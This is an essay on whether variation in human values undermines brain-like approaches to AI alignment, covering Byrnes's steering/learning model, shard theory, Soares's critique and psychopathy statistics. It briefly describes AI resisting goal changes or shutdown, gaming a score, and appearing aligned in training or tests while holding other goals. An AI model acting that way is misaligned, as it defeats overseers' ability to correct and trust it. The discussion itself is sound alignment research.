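# Does the diversity of human values undermine brain-like approaches to aligning AI?

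## How inborn drives attach to learned concepts, and why human diversity looks like a problem

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full breadth of human competence, that would learn and plan by the same broad methods as the human brain. Anyone who built one would face the alignment problem, which Steven Byrnes defines in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 10. The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026) as the challenge of building an AGI that has the motivations its designers wanted.

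Some researchers look to the human brain for a way to align AI. A newborn has no notion of friendship or justice, yet most adults care about their friends and many care about strangers. So the brain must contain machinery that develops concern for others from innate drives, which are inborn sources of reward or displeasure such as pain or the pleasure of company. Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, suggests in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* that engineers could reverse-engineer the drives behind human compassion and norm-following, remove the nastier ones and install the rest in a machine, which he calls a social-instinct AGI. Its designers would be confident in it because they understood the process that formed its values, and they would not have to write those values down.

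Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, says the best way to align AI is to copy the process that forms human values. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, he compares this to copying a painting. A photograph gets the colours right but misses the brushwork, the smell of the paint and anything else nobody thought to record. A second painter would make a worse likeness, but it would match the original in some respects that nobody had listed. Pope expects human values to have many such features, so he would rather repeat the process than specify the result.

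The process that forms human values produces very different people, including hospice nurses, pacifists, con artists, torturers, and a small number who seem to have no concern for anyone else. If its results vary this much in humans, it may not be safe to trust a similar process in a machine. How serious this worry is depends on how the process works, and in particular on how a drive present at birth comes to be about something a person learns twenty years later.

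### What genes can and cannot wire up

Genes can easily specify a reflex. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes gives the example of a mouse. An expanding dark blob in the upper part of its visual field often means a bird, and the mouse brain has an innate blob detector connected directly to a circuit for running away.

Inborn drives are harder to attach to learned concepts than to sensory cues. Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Pope, explains why with an analogy to AI in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose engineers want a neural network to value trees. The network will probably form some concept of a tree during training, but nobody can say beforehand which of its units will hold that concept, so nobody can write a reward function in advance that reads the network's estimate of how many trees there are. Turner thinks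 the same limit applies to genes and the human brain. Genes can build a detector for cute faces because signals from the eye arrive along a predictable path, but they cannot build one for thoughts about death, family, cheating on a partner or another person's higher status, because those concepts form during life and their location in the brain is unpredictable.

Turner argues that a circuit could not rely on the concept of a person forming in roughly the same spot in every brain. People blind from birth develop a very different layout of functional areas, so the circuit would check the wrong place in them. He first put the chance that genes directly reach several interesting mental events at under 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after an argument with a colleague, and then lowered it to 3.

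One commenter under the essay objected that evolution must have overcome this obstacle many times, by a process the commenter called proxy matching. A crude inborn circuit that correlates with the right concept early in life trains a learned circuit, which then replaces it. Turner's argument rules out only direct routes, and this one is indirect. The interesting question is how the indirect route works.

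### Steering and learning

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In his view, it starts life close to random and gets its content from experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its wiring comes mostly from the genes. It raises goosebumps in the cold and releases digestive enzymes at meals. It also sends reward signals to the learning subsystem, much like the reward function in an AI system, which scores what happens so that behaviour leading to high scores is strengthened. On this view, human and squirrel cortexes run vaguely similar learning algorithms, but squirrels learn to bury nuts because their brainstems reward them for it.

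Nothing in the steering subsystem corresponds to debt, popularity or soy sauce. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines an acquaintance making a remark about politics that implies Byrnes is stupid. Some pattern of firing in his cortex represents the insult, and some circuit in his hypothalamus or brainstem has to react to it. Genes can't wire those neurons together, for the reason Turner gives. Learning doesn't fully explain the connection either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that marks its guesses as right or wrong, and the source of that signal also has to be explained.

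Grounding closes this gap. It is the process by which an inborn drive comes to respond to a concept learned during life. A drive's target is the concept, person or kind of thing it ends up attached to.

### Anna and Tom

Take a four-year-old, Anna, and a new boy at her playgroup, Tom.

When Tom walks in, a detector in Anna's brainstem responds to the rough pattern of a face or the sound of a voice, much as the mouse's detector responds to the blob. Byrnes thinks all such detectors switch on a common signal that amounts to "person here" but doesn't identify the person.

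Anna's eyes and attention turn involuntarily to Tom. This matters because learning attaches a reaction to whatever is active in the cortex at the time. If she kept daydreaming about cake, the reaction would attach to cake. The shift in attention replaces the daydream with concepts of Tom, so the reaction attaches to those instead.

Then Tom laughs and hands her a brick. Steering circuits for play and company fire, and a reward follows.

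Byrnes proposes that circuits mostly in the striatum and amygdala, which he calls short-term predictors or Thought Assessors, each use cortical activity to predict a steering signal. When a prediction is wrong, the connections from the active concepts change to reduce the error. In the simplest textbook version, the connection from the concept "Tom" changes by η × (r − p), where r is the reward that arrived, p is the reward the circuit predicted and η is a learning rate. If η is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the prediction starts at zero, the prediction that "Tom" evokes rises to 0.5 after one good afternoon, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three.

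From then on, the predictor can fire without the face detector. When somebody mentions Tom at breakfast, the concept of Tom becomes active and the predictor fires, even though Tom isn't there. The drive, which at first responded to anything roughly face-shaped, is now directed at a particular boy.

The predictor that matters most for decisions is the value function, the learned estimate of how good a plan or situation is. For example, when Anna thinks of going to Tom's house, her value function assigns the idea a high value, and she starts asking for her shoes. The value function can differ from the reward function. If Tom finds a new best friend and ignores her, the rewards stop at once, but the value she has learned to assign to visiting him stays high until enough disappointments lower it. A person's values, in the ordinary sense, are closer to the value function than to the drives.

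Anna can like Tom's company without caring how he is doing, just as a child can like a tricycle. Byrnes explains concern by another mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Some of Anna's predictors have learned from her own body. She is usually in pain when her cortex represents pain, so the concept of pain comes to predict the steering signal for pain. When Tom falls over and cries, the "person here" signal comes on and, Byrnes proposes, briefly shuts out Anna's attention to her own bodily sensations. Any feeling her cortex represents in that fraction of a second is therefore about what she sees, which is Tom with a scraped knee. The pain predictor fires together with "person here", and the combination can serve as a signal that this person is hurting, without any part of the steering subsystem having to represent Tom or his injury.

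Whether Anna minds depends on how she feels about him. Byrnes adds a signal that runs from friend to enemy and another that tracks how much is at stake. His diagrams compress to something like this:

reward = stakes × friendliness × apparent pleasure

Friendliness is negative for enemies, and pleasure is negative when the other person suffers. If Tom is a friend, his pain is unpleasant for Anna, and she learns that fetching a grown-up makes it stop. If Tom is the boy who bites, the two negatives multiply to a positive and she enjoys his fall. One circuit thus yields both compassion and spite. (Byrnes has since developed the idea under the names Sympathy Reward and, for a related drive to be liked, Approval Reward.)

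Fairness is further from anything a brainstem could detect. In this framework, social drives react only to what other people seem to feel, never directly to what they think or see. A child would therefore have to learn to value equal shares through other people's feelings about them, such as a cheated friend's anger or a parent's pleasure. This is an extrapolation from the model, and a more speculative one than the scraped knee example.

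Byrnes regards the inborn detectors and the predictors as rock-solid, feels "pretty good" about the brief simulation of another person's feelings, and describes the compassion circuit as speculative and oversimplified at best. A sympathetic essay in Asterisk magazine lists some support from biology. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would look for many specific inborn rules. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animals to seek company. These findings support the idea that the steering subsystem contains elaborate social wiring, but they don't test the step in which a person feels another's pain. The essay calls the theory far from validated in its details.

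### Shard theory's version

Shard theory is similar but assumes fewer inborn mechanisms. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, uses the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as "tell a joke" or "go and see her". In reinforcement learning, this step is called credit assignment. With repetition, these thoughts build up into a friendship-shard. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. The friendship-shard becomes active when the friend is nearby and pushes towards more time together. A person's values are the whole collection of their shards, which can conflict with one another.

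The theory assumes that the cortex holds little behavioural information at birth, that it learns most of what it knows by predicting its sensory input, and that fairly simple hardwired circuits supply the rewards. When his interviewer describes the cortex at birth as "randomly scrambled", Pope qualifies this, saying that genes do set up the various cortical areas but give few instructions about behaviour.

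Studies of face perception cast some doubt on that picture. *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe, 2018) reviews brain scans of human and macaque infants and reports that cortical regions with a preference for faces are already present, in an arrangement that resembles the adult one. It adds that early learning could still explain the arrangement. Another study, described in The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*, complicates the steering side of the account. It finds that the superior colliculus, the brainstem structure where Byrnes tentatively places his face detector, responds to faces by way of the visual cortex. If that cortical stage depends on learning, the detector is less purely inborn than the story of Anna and Tom requires. Neither result refutes the general account. Turner notes that genes could be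 unable to specify human values directly even if the cortex does not learn from scratch, and Byrnes needs only some crude inborn signal for people, which could also be a voice or a touch.

Byrnes and the shard theorists both hold that genes cannot address learned concepts, that simple inborn signals train a large learning system, and that what people end up valuing differs from what their brains reward. They disagree about how much specific social circuitry is inborn. Byrnes expects many special-purpose circuits, and neuroscientists would have to work out each one before anyone could copy it. Turner infers that the inborn part is relatively simple, consisting mostly of learning architecture, broad reward systems and the settings of different brain regions. To explain why an adult lacks compassion, a follower of Byrnes would look first for a missing or weak circuit, while a shard theorist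 would give more weight to the person's history of rewards.

Pope sees a "startling degree of convergence" between brains and language models, since both learn mostly by prediction with some reinforcement on top. Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which he considers profoundly different from anything in biology. Evidence from today's models therefore counts for much more on Pope's view than on Byrnes's.

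### The objection

Grounding is loose, in that the same inborn drive can attach to different objects. Geese are the clearest example. About 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a salient object, which it then follows around. The object is nearly always its mother, but in her absence it may be a boot or a box. Byrnes explains this with a crude detector for mother-like things and a predictor that learns whatever the detector picks out, then permanently stops learning. The drive works correctly whether the gosling attaches to its mother or to a boot.

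People's drives plainly have more than one possible target as well, and this gives the objection to brain-like alignment its force. In full it goes:

1. Humans have similar inborn drives and similar brains, and they still end up with very different values. A few end up with no concern for others.
2. So the process that turns drives into values constrains those values only loosely.
3. A powerful AI needs values within tight limits, because a small error could be disastrous.
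4. So designers cannot trust this process to align a powerful AI.

Byrnes himself makes the best case for premise 3. He appeals to Goodhart's law, by which a system that optimises a measure of what people want improves that measure to the detriment of everything else. In one story, a Soviet shoe factory earned its bonus by the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. He also cites instrumental convergence, the observation that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources. For example, an AI that wants only to cure cancer has a motive to stop its programmers from changing that goal. Together, these effects mean that small errors in an AI's motivations can lead to outcomes very far from those intended.

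However, most of his examples involve a single score, such as the number of shoes made or survival time in Tetris, which one program extended indefinitely by pausing the game. A person with somewhat skewed values rarely has only one goal, since affection, shame, boredom and fatigue all affect the same decisions. Premise 3 may therefore apply less to an agent with a similar mix of drives than the shoe factory example suggests. On the other hand, other people can usually stop a person with bad values, but there might be nobody able to stop a sufficiently powerful AI.

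Premise 1 conflates two kinds of diversity. People differ in their particular values, such as which friends they care about, which god they worship, whether they put loyalty above honesty, and how much a stranger's child counts against their own. Some people also seem to lack basic concern for others. People with different particular values may have much the same drives, attached to different targets. In people who lack basic concern, the drive itself may be weak or absent, or may never have found a target. A designer could accept much of the diversity in particular values, since an AI with the tastes of a Norwegian Lutheran or a Brazilian atheist would be a success by most standards. But an AI with no concern for people would be catastrophic, and alignment research exists to prevent that.

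The line between the two is not always clear. A man may be devoted to his family and regard the people across the river as vermin. His compassion circuit works as Byrnes describes, but his compassion extends to few people and turns into hostility toward those across the river. For them, he is effectively no better than a man with no compassion. Similarly, an AI could have working social drives that target only other AIs or its developers' shareholders, which would leave the rest of humanity in the same position as the people across the river. Differences in particular values are harmless only as long as the drives still target people in general.

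### Where the differences come from

The inference from premise 1 to premise 2 needs the inputs to be about the same from person to person. They may not be.

People may start with different drives. Byrnes treats variation as a sign that a drive is inborn. He points out that some people are far more sensitive to pain or hunger than others, whereas practically everyone learns to scratch an itch with a fingernail. The wish to be liked, he says, varies as much as sensitivity to pain does, and seems to be missing in some psychopaths. Variation is a weak general test of whether something is inborn, because learned things such as languages and religions also vary enormously. But his argument shows how drives that differ in strength could account for people's different values.

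People's experiences differ too, including who was present when they were rewarded and which behaviour earned a smile. Experience can also magnify a small inborn difference. Byrnes describes a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her social circuit therefore tends to fire when the other person is thinking about her, and over the years she comes to want admiration more than she wants others to be happy. Someone with the same circuit but a different pattern of reactions might become mainly compassionate.

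Chance also contributes to human diversity. If the learning subsystem starts out nearly random, two brains with identical genes and upbringings would still begin with different connections. Small accidents can also compound. For example, a child who enjoys her first afternoon with Tom might ask for another, but she might not if she had a stomach ache that day.

A little statistics makes it clear what the objection has to show. Let V be a person's concern for others on some scale, D their drives and X their experience. The total spread of V in a population splits exactly into two parts:

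Var(V) = Var(E[V | D, X]) + E[Var(V | D, X)]

The term before the plus sign is the spread that comes from people having different drives and experiences. The term after it is the spread that would remain among people with identical drives and experiences, which is due to chance. The diversity we see among people is the total of the two, so it doesn't show how large each one is. If most of it is chance, the objection is strong, because the result would still be largely random even if a designer copied the drives and upbringing perfectly. If most of it comes from drives and experience, the results may vary little once those inputs are fixed.

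If the outcome depends heavily on its inputs, a slightly flawed copy of human compassion could turn out very different from the original. Byrnes expects the copy to be imperfect. He suggests that a realistic hope is to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry responsible for 80 per cent of human social behaviour.

He also points out that the argument would be much easier for an AI whose drives, body, upbringing and abilities all fell within the human distribution, the range found among actual people. Designers could then expect it to turn out as humans do. No AI will meet that condition. An AI will probably have no human body or childhood, and it may have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a skull. Its designers would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to form values, which Byrnes describes as a textbook nobody has written yet.

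Defenders of the brain-like approach have three replies. First, most people, despite their differences, grow up to care about others. Second, an AI's designer, unlike a parent, chooses the drives and much of the training environment, meaning everything the system experiences while its values are forming. Third, variation among people shows which inputs change the result and could therefore be adjusted, so some researchers find it encouraging.

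## The 2022 dispute over whether human variation is good or bad news

The optimistic reading of human variation comes from a public argument in 2022. That July, Turner published an essay claiming that humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment. He wrote the text himself, but it builds on a habit he credits to Pope of asking how humans get past any given hard alignment problem.

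Turner's example was a standard puzzle in the field, which is to describe a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond has a precise definition (carbon atoms each bonded to four others), so the puzzle is meant to isolate the problem of making an AI care about something in the world rather than its own sensor readings. Researchers had approached it through idealised mathematical agents that nobody could build. Turner granted that there was some evidence for starting with such agents, but thought it far too weak to support such specific ideas. He compared the method to a friend hearing that you've lost your phone and asking whether you've checked a particular latitude and longitude in the southern hemisphere.

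Some people, however, already care about diamonds. Genes don't encode the concept, so some process during those people's lives must have led them to value diamonds. Turner imagined an alien who says its civilisation solved alignment long ago by training protein computers on crude reward signals. The alien has forgotten the details and can't promise that the method works for smarter machines, but it leaves a few billion of the computers to inspect. Turner thought many alignment researchers should then make it their top priority to work out how the aliens achieved this.

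He wanted to understand how human values form well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds, then adjust the process to get one that presses green buttons. He did not argue that AIs will turn out tolerably well because humans do. He allowed that human value formation might have so many parts, each with a large effect, that researchers would do better to study simpler artificial agents, but he thought the evidence for that much complexity was surprisingly weak.

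One reader compared Turner's claim to announcing that nuclear forces provide an untapped wealth of energy, which is true but doesn't help anyone who lacks a reactor design. A defender replied that physicists had at least tried hard to tap nuclear energy, while almost nobody had put comparable effort into studying humans for alignment. Both points seem right. Turner had an argument for studying humans, but at that stage he had only fragments of a mechanism.

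### The objections from variability and from power

A commenter called every alignment strategy based on empathy "hopelessly naive", arguing that empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce and that an AI will face no such pressure. The commenter added that even humans vary hugely in how strongly they feel social emotions and in how much those emotions affect what they do. The commenter also argued that people tamper with these emotions, taking MDMA to feel more love or giving soldiers drugs to make them feel less, and that an AI could tamper with its own much more easily.

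The defenders answered the evolutionary part by arguing that a missing evolutionary history does not rule out empathy in machines, just as the Wright brothers did not have to re-evolve birds to build a flying machine. Although no bird can lift a ton, the aerodynamic principles that keep birds in the air also work for machines that lift hundreds of tons.

The analogy does show that engineers can take a principle from an animal without repeating the animal's history, and then go far beyond the animal. But the Wrights could measure lift in a wind tunnel and see when a wing failed to fly, whereas an AI with no concern for people might pass every test of kindness its designers thought of. The Wrights also had to work out which features of a bird mattered. They kept the curved wing and dropped the feathers and the flapping, but nobody has yet worked out which features of human compassion to keep.

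The defenders answered the tampering objection with shard theory, which holds that reward shapes what people want without necessarily becoming what they want. Most people, for example, would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they love. This is a good answer for an agent whose concern is already strong, but a weaker one for an agent with a faint concern and many competing desires. It also fits the soldiers in the objection less well, because other people were deciding for them.

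Another commenter argued that much of the reason humans treat one another decently may be that they have roughly similar abilities. Humans treat animals, which are far weaker, much worse. The commenter would not expect much goodwill from a person who had held all the power in the world since birth and had learned to settle any conflict by destroying the other side.

Defenders replied that parents have enormous power over small children and usually love them, and that many people are devoted to their pets. A vegan cited himself as an example. He sees animals as morally equal to human children, and he suspected that his parental instincts had spread to a wider range of creatures. He added that designers need to make only one artificial mind care about the weak, not a whole species, so they can ignore the average person and study how unusually caring people got that way.

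His case shows that an intelligent agent can care about the weak, but not that such agents usually do. The commenter who had raised power also suggested that healthy people have a selfish reason to support the norm that everyone counts equally, because they may fall ill and need it. Once the norm exists, it tends to spread to cover people who never had any power, though how far it spreads seems to depend on accidents. An AI that expects never to be weak has no such reason to support the norm. One defender conceded the case of the person with lifelong total power, which comes up again in the discussion of Byrnes's 2026 proposal.

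### Ten bits of selection

One reply to the first objection, from the shard theorists' side, was that the wide variation in human kindness is a reason for optimism, although people often take it to mean that humans aren't good enough to learn from. Picking the most caring person out of a thousand applies only about 10 bits of selection to whatever produces caring in humans. If that machinery had no room left for improvement, according to the reply, people would differ very little in how much they care.

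Each bit here halves the group being chosen from. Choosing the better half takes one bit, the best quarter takes two, and the best in a thousand takes log₂(1000) ≈ 9.97. (The reply uses "top-1000" human loosely. Literally, it would mean one of the thousand most caring people among eight billion, which would take about 23 bits.) Ten bits is only as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, and engineers routinely put far more than that into a design.

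Ten bits of selection are enough to pick one option out of about 1,000. If concern for others follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the highest of 1,000 random draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. A man that far above the mean in height would be about two metres tall in many countries.

That figure assumes that the selector can see how much each person cares. In practice the selector has a test, perhaps a questionnaire or a record of donations. If the score correlates with real concern at r, and both follow a bell curve, the expected gain in real concern is

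gain = r × 3.24 standard deviations.

With a correlation of r = 0.5, which would be respectable for a psychological test, the gain is 1.62 standard deviations. About one person in nineteen cares more than that, so ten bits of selection on the test achieve roughly what four bits would achieve with a perfect test. There is also around a 3 per cent chance that the person selected cares less than average. That person might be a con artist, or might just enjoy answering questions about their own generosity.

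Selection has diminishing returns. Picking the best of a million takes 20 bits, and the best is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the bits from 10 to 20 raises the gain by only half. If the test is imperfect, further selection also favors whatever raises scores without raising concern.

The deeper difficulty is that bits measure rarity within a particular population. Picking the copy with the fewest misprints from a thousand copies of a novel takes ten bits, however many bits it would take to write the novel. Every human in the sample already has a human brain and human drives, and nearly all had someone to bring them up. The ten bits separate a median person from a very kind one. The distance from an arbitrary AI to a median person could be much larger, and we can't measure it from human variation.

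### Whether variation shows room for improvement

Animal breeding gives some support to the claim that people would vary little if nothing could be improved. Wolves vary in size, and by repeatedly selecting among their descendants, breeders who knew no genetics produced chihuahuas, which are smaller than any wolf. They also produced pugs that struggle to breathe, because selecting for one trait changes others too.

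Eyesight is a less encouraging case. People's eyesight varies enormously, but the best human vision is close to the limit set by the optics of the eye and the spacing of cells in the retina. Most of the variation comes from eyes that fall short of that limit. Kindness could vary for a similar reason, with most of the spread coming from people in whom something failed to develop. The kindest people would then be those in whom it developed properly, and much greater kindness might require a different design.

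A small spread among humans also wouldn't have shown that kindness had reached its limit. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second in anyone, yet a wire carries a signal over a million times faster. Variation is therefore modest evidence that the machinery can be pushed further, and the aircraft analogy doesn't depend on it.

A designer would also have to know what to adjust. Finding the kindest person in a thousand doesn't show why she is kind. It may be because her compassion circuit is strong, because she is hard to frighten, because a grandmother influenced her, or by luck. These causes have very different consequences for an AI. Luck in particular can't be copied, and picking the best of a thousand partly selects for it.

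Suppose that half of the variance in concern comes from drives and experiences, which a designer could in principle reproduce, and half from chance. If the two effects simply add up, a copy made by reproducing the winner's drives and experiences will have, on average, half of her advantage.

| What the selector can do | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Share of people who care more |
|---|---|---|
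| See real concern perfectly and copy the winner exactly | 3.24 | 0.06% |
| Use a test with r = 0.5 and copy the winner exactly | 1.62 | 5% |
| Use the same test and copy only her drives and experiences | 0.81 | 21% |

In the last case, even after choosing one person from a thousand, one person in five is more caring than the resulting copy. The 50 per cent share is only an illustration, and twin studies offer some evidence about the real share.

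Variation in human values is more useful for studying what causes those values than for choosing whom to copy. If two groups differ in whether they care about animals, researchers can look for other differences between them, guess which one is the cause, and test the guess by changing that one thing in an artificial learner. Turner's defenders mostly had this use in mind. The ten-bits reply rejected "mindlessly" copying the median human and argued for understanding the underlying machinery well enough to scale it up, "if doing so is possible". Read this way, the argument supports a research programme but doesn't show that the programme will succeed.

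It also equates greater concern with better alignment, but the two can differ. The vegan commenter is probably more compassionate than most people, yet if an AI with his values ran the food supply, most of humanity would consider it badly misaligned. As a person's compassion extends to more kinds of creature, it can move further from what the people around them want. A designer would have to choose whom the AI should care about as well as how much.

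### Soares's case that niceness is unnatural

The most thorough opposition came later in 2022 from Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group long pessimistic about alignment. Soares argued that niceness is unnatural. He was responding to the hope, which he attributed to the shard theorists among others, that a young mind trained among other agents and rewarded for playing well with them will often come to care about them for their own sake.

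He first stated the best evidence for that hope. Sociopathy has not spread through the whole human population, so callousness evidently isn't a simple way to have more children. People are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, and the pretenders do worse as a result, so genuine concern is an advantage if others can verify it.

Soares replied that caring about others is only one of several ways to win allies, which our ancestors needed. An agent can also build a long record of honesty, make its thoughts easy for others to read, or merge completely with a potential partner. An AI under pressure to cooperate might do any of these without ever caring about anyone.

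Soares next argued that human niceness has many adjustable details, such as how much of another person's goals you adopt, how long your patience lasts, and which kinds of cheating make you angry. Humans have one set of answers, which came from their ancestry and from brains built of slow, energy-limited neurons. A very different mind could fill in the details differently and end up with something humans would not recognise as nice. For example, he said, people know roughly how power corrupts humans and can guard against it, but a different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody was watching for.

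Soares's main example was empathy. Humans may model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. In an AI, separate components might do the various jobs that pain does in humans, and the AI might represent people in a quite different format from the one it uses for itself. The same training that gives a child empathy could then leave the AI with none. Soares did not insist on this theory, but he argued that kindness must depend on some specific features of the brain, and that an AI is likely to lack some of them.

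His last argument would apply even if training went well. An intelligent agent eventually notices conflicts among its motives and tries to resolve them. For example, an AI's kindness might be active only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. A person who noticed this in himself might decide to care about distant people too, but the AI might decide that its feeling for the nearby person was a mistake and discard it. Small differences in how an agent resolves such conflicts could lead to very large differences in its final values.

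### How far the replies go

Soares's argument about allies works well against a plan to breed kind AIs by letting many of them compete in an environment that favours cooperation. Byrnes agreed in the comments that such a plan would be a bad idea, but pointed out that the shard theorists were talking about learning within a lifetime and had themselves called evolution a bad analogy. A reviewer of most of the shard theory essays, who broadly agreed with them, similarly argued that evolution shaped niceness through the design of the human brain, so engineers who understood that design could ignore its evolutionary history. This reply seems correct, but it is less reassuring where developers don't know what design they want and simply reward an AI for behaving nicely.

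The reviewer accepted the argument about empathy but treated it as a design constraint. If caring depends on modelling others with the circuits one uses for oneself, engineers should build the AI to work that way. The reviewer also cared little about reproducing "everyday niceness circa 2022" in detail, and thought one of the hard parts was getting an AI to care about other agents at all. Byrnes was closer to Soares's view. He thought that copying human social drives exactly into an AI and declaring alignment solved would almost certainly be a very bad plan, since the drives may depend on having a human body and growing up at human speed in a human family. He wanted to understand the drives in order to adapt them.

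Soares and the people he was criticising differ less on this point than the titles of their essays suggest, because both sides expect kindness to depend on particular machinery. Soares concludes that an AI probably won't have that machinery, and the others conclude that someone should find out what it is. Another commenter proposed calling niceness contingent, since it occurs often and reliably in nature.

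The remaining dispute is over how sensitive kindness is to its details. One reader complained that Soares had assumed high sensitivity without arguing for it. Human variation gives a partial answer. People differ in how long they hold a grudge and which kinds of cheating enrage them, yet most are still recognisably kind to someone, so moderate changes to the details Soares listed don't usually destroy kindness. But the diversity of human values can't test Soares's worry about empathy, because everyone in that sample has a human brain and the worry concerns changes far larger than any found between two humans.

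John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whom Soares had named among the optimists, took an intermediate position. He thought niceness and cooperation were more likely than human values as a whole to be natural abstractions, meaning concepts that many different minds would arrive at independently. He wasn't confident, and he agreed with Soares that the human versions might be specific to a world populated mainly by human minds. A commenter in a separate discussion similarly suggested that if humans learn to value cooperation by dealing with one another, AIs that deal mostly with other AIs during training may learn to care about AIs.

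One participant suggested that if kindness is complicated, designers could instead have an AI aim to increase people's ability to achieve whatever they want, which is a simpler goal and requires no list of human values. Another objected that an easy way to make people more capable is to change them drastically, and their present values might not survive. The first replied that the AI could more easily improve itself and act on people's behalf, and the second conceded this. They agreed that the goal might be somewhat easier to instil than human values, with the usual risk that an AI learns to score well in training but has a different goal.

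The shard theorists had the least to offer on how reflection would change an AI's values. The reviewer argued that an AI that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will avoid changes it foresees would remove that value. Parents, similarly, don't generally reason themselves out of loving their children. But the reviewer agreed that the AI must first come to hold and approve of the value, and that getting it to do so is probably difficult. Turner had listed the same problem as open in his plan for a diamond-making AI. Another reader asked Soares what standard an AI would use to choose between several consistent sets of final values when its final values were themselves changing. Without an answer, it's hard to say whether kindness would usually survive. Filan (2023) asked Pope in an interview whether superhuman AI would be a ruthlessly coherent optimiser or "a mishmash of contextually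 activated desires". Soares's argument is most threatening if reflection turns the second kind of AI into the first.

### What they wrote afterwards

Turner soon narrowed one of his claims after further discussion. He added a note saying his objection was that the article he was criticising had turned to idealised agents on too little evidence, not that there was no valid reason to study them. He kept his main thesis, that humans are evidence because they contain working mechanisms.

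Soares extended his criticism from niceness to the other values that shard theorists hoped to train. He wrote that Turner's plan for a diamond-making AI would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, rather than a general intelligence. He later argued with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, over whether an AI might be slightly nice to humans, as humans are slightly nice to animals. Christiano thought this fairly plausible, and neither persuaded the other.

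Pope moved from human brains to the methods that train neural networks. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, that current machine-learning methods could lead all the way to AGI. He wrote that improvements in AI capability had usually worked well with existing alignment techniques, and he expected that to continue. In a later comment, he stressed that white-box optimisation gives better control than black-box optimisation, even to someone who doesn't understand how the system works inside. A white-box method, such as the one that trains neural networks, has access to every internal connection and computes how to change each one. A black-box method tries out whole systems and keeps those that do well.

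By that standard, picking the kindest person in a thousand is a black-box method, so a developer training a network has far better tools than the ten-bits argument assumes. But those tools improve whatever the developer measures. If the measure correlates with real concern at only 0.5, a more powerful optimiser will be better at raising the score but won't close the gap between the score and the concern.

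Turner, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also cites experiments on neural networks as evidence for shard theory. He and several younger researchers studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes, and he considers this work strong evidence that trained networks learn a blend of goals that different situations activate. He had also expected that adding a "be truthful" signal to a language model's internal activity would make the model more truthful in general. The signal raised scores on a truthfulness test by over 10 per cent in early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, but in the next version it did no better than well-written instructions, and the project ended. In January 2025 Turner listed this among his mistakes and called it slight evidence against shard theory. Neither experiment bears on whether anyone can scale up human compassion, since neither network had anything like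 human social drives.

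## Psychopathy: people who grow up without concern for others

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, a lack of remorse and a readiness to exploit other people. It is the closest human counterpart to what alignment researchers fear most, a capable agent that understands people and does not care what happens to them. Byrnes cites psychopaths as evidence that concern for others is a separate component that engineers would have to build in. A critic can cite them as evidence that the process that produces this concern in humans fails too often to rely on. Both arguments depend on how common psychopathy is and what causes it.

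### Who counts as a psychopath

In the 1940s the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley distinguished psychopathy from criminality. The people he described were charming and rational but felt no shame and could not love, and some never broke the law. Robert Hare later turned much of this description into the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), now the standard test for psychopathy in prisons. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40. Researchers usually classify people who score 30 or above as psychopaths.

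Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and it gives points for juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and a varied criminal record. Only eight items, known as Factor 1, cover manipulation and coldness, such as lying, lack of remorse and lack of empathy. Someone who got full marks on these eight and zero on the rest would score 16, barely half the score needed to be classed as a psychopath. The checklist therefore misses cold people who lead orderly lives, so counting psychopaths does not measure how many people lack concern for others.

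The best overall estimate of how common psychopathy is comes from *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. It put the rate at 4.5 per cent, but the rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent.

| Group or instrument | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval |
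|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or its short version | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of companies and other organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

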